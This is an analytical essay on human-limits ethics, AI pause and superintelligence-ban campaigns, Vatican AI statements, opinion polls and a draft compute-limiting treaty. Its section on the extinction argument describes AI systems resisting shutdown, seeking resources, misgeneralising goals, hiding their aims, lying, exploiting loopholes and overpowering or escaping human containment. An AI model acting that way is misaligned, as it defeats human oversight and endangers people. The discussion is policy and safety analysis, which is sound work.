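Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, had already argued for a duty to preserve human life in a recognisable form. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he observed that older moral rules governed dealings between people alive at the same time, because nobody could do much to affect the distant future. Modern technology had changed that, so he proposed that people should act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Under this rule, people may gamble with their own lives but not with humanity's existence or essential nature, even for a large improvement. Jonas therefore wanted decision-makers to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. The half of the rule about humanity's existence covers machines that might wipe humanity out, and is a very cautious way of handling risk. Only the half about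 humanity's essential nature is an ethic of limits, and it requires an account of what makes human life "genuine". Jonas thought mortality was part of it, since death makes room for newcomers who see the world afresh.

The Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel also opposed genetic enhancement, but he did not share McKibben's emphasis on effort. In *The Case Against Perfection*, a 2004 essay that he later expanded into a book, he pointed out that sports fans admire players like Joe DiMaggio, who made baseball look easy. Sandel objected to the desire for mastery. He argued that parents who design a child lose their "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he took from the theologian William F. May, and the sense that talents are gifts. He thought this sense also supports solidarity, because successful people have a reason to share with others if they know that their abilities were luck. If traits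 were chosen, they could more easily say that the unlucky had been badly planned. Sandel's argument applies only to altering humans. A superintelligent machine would leave children's talents as unplanned as they are now, and it might make clever people humbler.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who trained as an engineer, was more concerned with what people make. Inventors have often lost control of their inventions by accident. In essays from the 2000s on nanotechnology and related fields, Dupuy argued that some engineers now wanted to lose control, because they aimed to build systems that would organise themselves and surprise their makers. He drew on von Neumann's conjecture that the simplest complete description of a very complex automaton's behaviour is the automaton itself. If so, its designer can find out what it will do only by running it. He also took from Hannah Arendt the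 idea that people can now start natural processes that they cannot reverse. His argument applies directly to machines, and it suits modern AI models fairly well, since developers train them without being able to set their goals by hand. But most of those developers would gladly have more control if they knew how to get it. Dupuy would have less to object to if they succeeded, so his argument is closer to a warning about risk than Sandel's.

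### Three objections and some replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered McKibben and like-minded writers in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguishes dignity as a moral status that entitles its holder to respect from dignity as an admirable quality that people have in different degrees, and he sees no reason why people with greatly extended lives or abilities should lack either. He notes that cancer and dementia are natural too, and that people are right to refuse them. He adds that modern humans, with their medicine and machines, might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer.

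Bostrom shows that an enhanced person could have dignity. McKibben could accept this and still think that she would have less claim to her achievements, or that her parents should not have chosen her enhancements. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord published a test that is harder for him to answer. They ask anyone who believes that more intelligence would be bad whether less would be good. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the current level is best, or admit to a status quo bias. McKibben can reply that he values the fact that nobody set the level, and that deliberately lowering it would destroy this as surely as raising it. That reply supports leaving the level unchosen, but it doesn't show that people have "enough" intelligence.

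Bostrom defends posthuman life, yet his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made him one of the best-known writers on the danger of losing control of AI. Someone who rejects every argument from human limits may still want to stop anyone from building a superintelligent machine.

The philosopher Ray Brassier attacked the idea of a proper limit in "Prometheanism and Its Critics" (2014). He uses "Prometheanism" to mean the view that there is no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far people can transform themselves and their world. His main target was Dupuy. On Brassier's reading, Dupuy believes that human life depends on a balance between what people are given and what they make, and that engineers who manufacture life upset this balance. Brassier asks why anyone should want to preserve it. Believers have a reason to respect the boundary if God set it, but if nobody set it, it only marks what people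 have so far been unable to change, which doesn't make it good.

This works against anyone who treats a limit as good because it is given. It works less well against McKibben and Sandel, who argue that particular limits benefit people, for example by supporting effort or solidarity. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a secular defence of the given. He argued that people have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something slightly better, much as someone might refuse to swap an old friend for a more entertaining one. That reason can be outweighed, so it supports caution about remaking humanity more readily than an absolute ban.

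Brassier wants people to remake the world together through reason, so he would have his own grounds to oppose a machine that took over that work. In *Brometheanism*, Alexander Galloway objects to Brassier's allies on political grounds. He discusses Prometheanism as a central theme of accelerationism, a movement that hopes to improve society by advancing technology, and argues that the movement is paternalistic and gives technology entrepreneurs exactly what they want from the left.

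Medicine raises a more familiar difficulty. American life expectancy rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 77 in 2003. If a writer in 1900 had declared that people lived long enough, and doctors had agreed, millions would have died early. McKibben was content with a lifespan that earlier generations could have called a violation of human limits. Sandel answers that medicine restores people to health and so respects their natural capacities, while enhancement tries to exceed them. But a vaccine gives a healthy child an immunity that nobody is born with, and most opponents of enhancement approve of vaccines.

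A defender of limits could stop distinguishing treatment from enhancement and ask instead whether an intervention decides what kind of person somebody will be. Vaccination and setting a broken leg do not. Under this test, many parents who carry a serious genetic disease could still screen their embryos for it, although screening is also a way of choosing among possible children. But the test would also allow much longer lives, so adopting it means giving up McKibben's claim that people already live long enough. It also does not cover machines, because building one does not decide anybody's character.

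### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

McKibben's worry about human effort has returned in campaigns against AI, usually alongside worries about danger. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) begins with a "race to replace" people as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. It was released in March, but the text published by the Future of Life Institute bears the date of a meeting in New Orleans that January. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, the former Democratic national security adviser Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division.

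Its clause on superintelligence is based on danger and consent. Like the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, it would prohibit development until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The surrounding clauses, which concern control, require that operators be able to shut down powerful systems promptly and forbid designing systems to replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown.

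Other clauses would make sense even if AI were perfectly controllable. The signatories say that AI should not supplant family, friendship and faith communities, that companies must not deprive children of experiences they need to grow, and that AI should empower its users instead of enfeebling them. The last of these closely resembles McKibben's argument. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main American trade union federation, added its own statement, which calls work "an essential element of human dignity". An obedient AI that did everybody's job would satisfy all the clauses on control but still conflict with that statement.

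The Declaration's firmest limit concerns legal personhood. It says that governments must never grant personhood to AI systems, and that developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". Unlike the clause on superintelligence, this rule for developers is a permanent prohibition. The Declaration does not give a reason for it. Such machines might compete with people for rights, or people might wrong them by using them as tools. The Declaration also does not say how a developer could tell that a system deserved personhood.

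The requirement for public buy-in could bring the argument from human limits back into the decision on superintelligence. Voters who believed a system was safe could still refuse it because they wanted people to keep running the world. In a web poll of 1,004 likely American voters published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% agreed with the clause and 9% disagreed. But the question combined scientific consensus on safety with public support, so the answers do not show how many people would object to a safe superintelligence.

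The campaigners put danger first when they address governments. In *Statement*, issued during the UN General Assembly in September, Anthony Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, promised a "prohuman future" and condemned the race to replace people. But all four of his demands were about safety and accountability: licences for AI companies, liability for harm, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and the exclusion from national markets of companies that fail basic safety requirements. Such demands are easier to put into law than a duty not to enfeeble people, because governments already regulate other industries in these ways.

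### Dignity and danger in Vatican documents

The Catholic Church has a much older account of human limits, and its recent documents discuss dignity and danger fairly separately. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that Pope Francis had approved. It says that some researchers' concern that AI could threaten whole regions or humanity itself "demands serious attention", but it treats misuse by malicious people as the more pressing problem (Vatican, 2025).

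The note then raises a religious objection to artificial general intelligence. People who look to a machine for meaning, as something greater than themselves, risk making it a substitute for God, which the note calls idolatry. This objection would apply even to a harmless machine. But idolatry lies in how people regard a machine, so they can avoid it and still build the machine. The note does not propose banning artificial general intelligence, and it describes technological progress as part of God's plan for creation.

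The Church has been stricter about altering people. In March 2026 the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, focused on transhumanism and posthumanism in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). Transhumanism is the hope of overcoming human biological limits with technology, while posthumanism expects humanity to become something else. The commission saw profound risks to human identity and dignity. It also warned that a "world ruled by machines" could put a "virtual God" in place of the living one, according to Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*. *Antiqua et nova* explains the Church's underlying objection in a footnote. Both movements treat the body as an obstacle, while the Church teaches that a person is body and soul together. This objection is closer to McKibben's argument than the Vatican's warnings about catastrophe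 are, although his case does not depend on a soul.

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. Leo XIV said that AI had to be "disarmed" when he presented the letter ten days later. According to the Vatican's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), he meant freeing it from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death". He was mostly asking people to change what AI is for, although the word "disarmed" sounds like relinquishment.

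Leo was more specific in a short address on 30 October. *Report from the Vatican*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), reproduces part of it. Leo said that people have a responsibility to guide and change AI and, "when necessary, reject its applications". He argued from danger, saying that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. His objection to legal personhood for AI was partly about dignity. Machines, he said, quoting his encyclical, "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He also had a practical worry that people harmed by an AI would confront "a faceless entity" with no human to hold responsible.

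The only ban Leo requested in these remarks was on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision and which states were about to discuss in Geneva. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross had called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" and warned of harm to civilians. *Antiqua et nova* quotes a similar statement by Francis: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Someone who holds this view would still object to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. The proposed ban is the clearest case in the Vatican's recent statements of an ethic of limits leading to a prohibition, and it applies to a particular use of AI, however intelligent the system is.

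The Vatican has also given a platform to people who argue almost entirely from danger. In July 2026 it hosted about 200 participants, including 30 Nobel laureates and some 20 leading AI researchers, at the papal gardens in Castel Gandolfo. The declaration they adopted, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), compares the AI race with the nuclear arms race and calls for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. It also asks governments to forbid fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, unless people can monitor and halt it. A secular institute could have published the same demands, but Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who attended, thought the Church had added a larger audience. He told reporters that he might reach a million people, but the Pope could reach two billion (quoted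 in Religion Watch's *On/File*, 2026).

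## The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute organised two open letters calling for restraint in AI before it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In March 2023 it asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. In October 2025 it asked for a ban with no end date on superintelligence, which nobody had yet built.

### The call for a six-month pause

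The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public. The institute described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It warned of machine-made propaganda, the loss of even fulfilling jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and the institute replied that this point had come.

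The 2023 letter asked every laboratory to pause, publicly and verifiably, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Companies could still sell existing models and train smaller ones. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, subject to outside auditing, to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

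The 2023 letter asked for a six-month moratorium, but its reasoning supported a longer one. Its central principle was that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Researchers had no particular reason to expect that confidence by the end of the pause. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers conceded that the measures they wanted would take more than six months, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them.

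The pause letter's organisers cited the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. Many of the biologists who called for a halt in that case were giving up their own experiments, while most of the letter's signatories were asking other people to stop.

The early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both of whom had advised on the text. Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. *Why They're Worried*, by two MIT students (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), puts the total at over 50,000 within two months, while the institute's own page shows 31,810. The institute admitted that people had maliciously added others' names after the letter leaked early, so the lower figure is probably safer.

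### Too short, too vague, or aimed at the wrong harms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In Time magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed even a six-month pause because he thought it would benefit China.

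The organisers answered the second worry by saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody would win by launching a system they could not control. The first point depends on the size of the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months in 2025, so it would have been much weaker by then. The first point also makes Yudkowsky's complaint harder to answer, because a pause too short to help rivals gives safety researchers little time.

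Other critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run and pausing runs above some threshold. OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate where the threshold would fall. A government could have required OpenAI to disclose the figure, but a voluntary pause relied on companies that were keeping such numbers secret from each other.

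The objection about present harms came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is cited in the letter's first footnote. They responded that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They supported some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks on synthetic media. The organisers said they cared about both kinds of harm and had backed laws against discrimination and misuse. That is a fair reply about their intentions, but stopping the next model would have done little about the harms of the current ones.

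### Why people signed, and what the laboratories did

Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, had signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents' worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, and they wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public.

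The sample was small, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. But Struckman and Kupiec approached some of the first experts to sign, whose names gave the letter much of its credibility. If even they did not expect or fully support a pause, the number of signatures is better evidence of unease about AI than of agreement with the letter's demand.

Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and he thought they had slowed down. The companies' public record offers little evidence of a slowdown. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard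 tests. Google was therefore doing what the letter had asked laboratories to stop. In July Anthropic and Meta released new models, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

The companies did take up some of the safety ideas. In July seven of them promised the White House they would let outside experts test their systems before release. Three days before the six months were up, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. These steps let each company keep building and decide for itself when to stop.

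### One sentence, clause by clause

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a shorter statement, which said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement did not commit them to any policy. The Future of Life Institute copied its brevity in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence of 30 words released on 22 October 2025, but added a demand.

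The sentence begins with a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The pause letter had named the laboratories, and governments as a fallback, but the *Statement* does not identify who should impose the ban. Because the ban covers development, keeping a finished system locked away would not be enough. This is difficult to apply, since a developer may not know what a training run will produce until it is over. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, writes as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in practice nobody should take an action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. On this reading, somebody has to forecast the result of each large training run before it starts.

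In the preamble, "superintelligence" means systems that clearly beat everyone at nearly every cognitive task. The institute's launch announcement, which it republished as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that a system outperform all humans at "most" such tasks. A machine that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the announcement's definition but not the preamble's. Developers may reach the lower level well before the higher one, so the choice of definition could determine when the ban takes effect.

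The phrase "not lifted before" makes this a conditional prohibition, whereas the 2023 pause would have ended automatically unless someone extended it. Read strictly, the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban, so a government could keep it after both were met. Russell told the institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the conditional wording but understates its effect, because nobody could build superintelligence while the prohibition lasted.

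The first condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The words "will be done" set a high standard, because scientists would have to agree that the people building superintelligence would do it safely, not merely that a safe method existed. The *Statement* names no body to judge this and does not say whether scientists employed by AI companies would count. Its supporters also differ on how safe superintelligence would have to be. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", while Mowshowitz thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and would accept a very low risk.

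The second condition, "strong public buy-in", does not specify which public must agree or how large a majority is needed. Americans might approve a project that people elsewhere rejected, although a loss of control would affect both. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog objected that no technology from fire to mobile phones had met such conditions. Inventors of most earlier technologies did not need anyone's permission. Governments now require evidence that a new drug is safe before companies may sell it, but requiring the public's consent in advance is more unusual.

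### From a named model to a class of system

The institute's 2023 letter set its threshold at GPT-4, a model that already existed, so leading laboratories would have had to stop work at once. By October 2025 several companies had surpassed GPT-4, and the old threshold would have covered ordinary commercial products. The *Statement* instead proposes banning a class of systems defined by what they can do. Mowshowitz pointed out that its loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time.

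This makes the ban easier to support but harder to apply. An inspector can measure how much computation a training run uses, but has no comparable measure of how close a model is to outperforming everyone at nearly everything. A company might also approach that level through many modest improvements, none of which looks decisive. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit computing power directly to avoid this problem.

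Supporters of the *Statement* argued that a ban would sacrifice little because narrower AI could provide most of the benefits. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" for superintelligence, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wanted tools that cure diseases but no autonomous machines smarter than people. Their argument resembles the case for making mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The line between useful tools and dangerous systems is less clear in AI, because companies build medical and scientific tools on the same general-purpose models that they are trying to make more capable.

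### Who signed in 2025

The initial signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of modern AI, along with Wozniak and Russell from the earlier letter. They ranged politically from Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice. Other signatories included former US Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, former Irish president Mary Robinson, papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also mentions eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had signed the statement on extinction, were not among the initial signatories, and neither was Musk.

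The count reached almost 65,000 by the end of October. The latest total on the Future of Life Institute's page of open letters is 134,015, more than four times the figure for the pause letter. An earlier count of 71,390 included 5,000 people who had signed the same text through Ekō, a campaign group. Petition signatories are self-selected, so the total doesn't measure wider public opinion. The institute released an opinion poll with the *Statement* to measure it.

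### The poll behind the 64%

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, reports the firm's online survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples such as designing better AI systems and outmanoeuvring human organisations. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

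Of all respondents, 64% opposed developing such systems under current conditions. The 64% included about 30% who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which is a stricter position than the *Statement*'s, and 34% who would allow it only after somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% of respondents accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

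Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible". Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes people who were unsure or were content to leave development to ordinary business, so it exaggerates the opposition. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), also reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers proved it safe. Many people must have supported both policies, although they are different.

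Two-thirds of respondents considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and about as many considered possible human extinction a good reason not to. Opposition was higher among people who knew more about what current AI can do, at 72% in the best-informed group and 49% in the least informed. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. This is some support for the idea of a scientific test, though respondents were not choosing a procedure for judging consensus.

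### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so the fall from 64% in the earlier survey to 58% does not show that opposition declined. Some voters may also have objected more to companies building such AI than to the technology itself.

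Polls by organisations with no link to the institute found widespread worry but less support for stopping development. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

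CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. These questions were about AI in general, so people who wanted to slow it down may still have wanted a ban on superintelligence.

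Poll results depend heavily on the alternatives offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which studies public opinion to inform AI policy, describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters that tested the same ban against different alternatives. The ban would have applied to systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
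|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Most voters evidently preferred a ban to doing nothing, but chose binding rules when those were offered instead. This ban resembles the 2023 pause more than the *Statement*, because it would have stopped the next generation of ordinary models. When the pollsters asked about superintelligence more directly, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That question offered no competing policy, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that the public broadly accepts the *Statement*'s condition about safety, but might accept strict regulation as a way of meeting it.

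### A demand without a mechanism

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the *Statement* counterproductive. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball argued that people would be much less willing to sign if the text described how the ban would work. He said that one country could not stop the others, so enforcement would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, who was then advising the White House on AI, agreed and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. The label is inaccurate because the signatories would allow AI short of superintelligence, but Ball's question about enforcement needs an answer.

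Ball objected most to the condition about safety. He said he did not understand how research could proceed under a ban that lasted until scientists had proved superintelligence safe, and that he would have stayed silent if the text had simply opposed ever building it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Scientists face a similar problem with mirror bacteria, which they cannot fully test without making them. AI researchers can learn something from weaker systems, but if the hardest problems of control appear only in much stronger ones, that evidence may never produce a consensus on safety.

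The preamble says that the *Statement* aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, a more limited purpose than passing a law. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This can matter when people hesitate to act alone. An AI researcher who privately opposes superintelligence may say nothing because she thinks her colleagues would dismiss her, and they may be silent for the same reason. They can see from a public list of names that others share their view.

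The writer Scott Alexander defended the *Statement* on these grounds, arguing that people can establish a shared concern first and work out specific plans later. Tegmark made a similar point about child labour, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Ball is right about the difficulty, but that does not mean people must keep quiet until they have a complete plan.

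The short text also suits this purpose better than the pause letter did. Vardi signed that letter in 2023 although he rejected almost every line, and a single sentence gives signatories much less to reject. They have still agreed only that the ban should exist. They might disagree about a particular definition, a limit on computing power or an inspection agency, and legislators who wrote bills on superintelligence in 2026 had to choose among such details.

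## A draft treaty against building superintelligence

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty, with fifteen articles and commentary, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The draft supplies the details that the *Statement on Superintelligence* left out. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example of what governments could sign, but admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. The treaty grew out of the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die.

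### The case that building it means extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this claim to a wide audience in a March 2023 Time article. He asked governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI and to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. The treaty includes such a cap and would let officials lower it, but it would leave the clusters running under supervision.

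Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expanded the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its claim covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly the present understanding of AI. A ban on these grounds could therefore end if the techniques and the understanding improved enough.

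*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks the argument into four claims, all of which have to be true. The first is that present techniques can reach superintelligence, because models improve with more computation and data and no barrier prevents it. Sceptics reply that the trend could stop, and that high test scores may not carry over to open-ended work. So far it has not stopped. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This makes an early plateau less likely, but it doesn't show that the same methods can reach superintelligence.

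The next claim is that such a system would not share human aims. Developers can neither specify a model's goals nor inspect them, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The system could endanger people simply by being indifferent to their survival. For example, researchers trained software agents to play a video game called CoinRun on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran to the end anyway. They had learned to reach the end of the level, although the researchers had meant them to fetch the coin. Barrett and colleagues note that experts dispute whether this result extends from simple game-playing agents to language models.

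Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei is right that people can change the odds, but careful training helps only if the training method can produce the right goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

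The third claim is that a misaligned superintelligence would overpower humanity and escape any attempt to contain it. Nobody has observed such a system, so people on both sides of the argument lack direct evidence. One objection is that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine power, because it would still need electricity, factories and human helpers, and defenders would have AI systems of their own. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, take far fewer resources than the defence against them. Defenders might also run out of time, even where they could eventually win.

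Finally, the argument assumes there would be no second chance. Nobody can learn from extinction, and a misaligned system might hide its aims until it was too late to stop it. Optimists expect weaker systems to fail first in visible ways, and hope to use those systems to help make later ones safe. Scher and colleagues call that an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on. Researchers have caught current models lying and exploiting loopholes, so some warnings do arrive in time, but a more capable model might hide such behavior better.

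The conclusion is less certain than any of the claims it depends on. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 41%. At 56% each, it falls to about 10%. The book's title is therefore justified only if every claim is nearly certain, but the case for the treaty doesn't need that much certainty, because Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

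Barrett and colleagues add that the case for a treaty also needs two claims that the book argues much less fully, namely that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues defend acting now by saying that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, and that chips and better algorithms will spread while governments wait.

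### What the treaty would prohibit

The treaty defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The usual definitions instead compare a system with people across many tasks. No inspector could safely test for such a destructive ability, so in practice the treaty limits the number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, that a developer can use to train a model.

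| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Ban |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a model anyone can download, with about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit. The treaty would let people keep using them but prevent major retraining. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows where the danger begins. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships to get below agreed limits.

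A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to submit all its training code and data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. If Brazil joined, a Brazilian university would need permission from both the United States and China to train a medium-sized model. The treaty's technical agency could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

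Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods for superintelligence. Governments would also have to be able to control misuse and monitor a single global project. Their plan is therefore a conditional prohibition, but the treaty's articles don't include these conditions. The articles give the treaty unlimited duration, so the ban would continue until the treaty's governing council amended it.

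### Finding and watching the chips

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make. The treaty measures computing capacity in units of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

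Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit the limits on training. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach the 10^22 threshold and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 could reach 10^24 in less than three hours, so inspectors would start with the largest sites.

The plan is to put clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those of more than 100 by the hundredth. The smallest clusters would take two years to find. This timetable conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit.

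Large sites are hard to hide. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat. Finding smaller clusters requires sales records, interviews and police work. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New chips would be easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.

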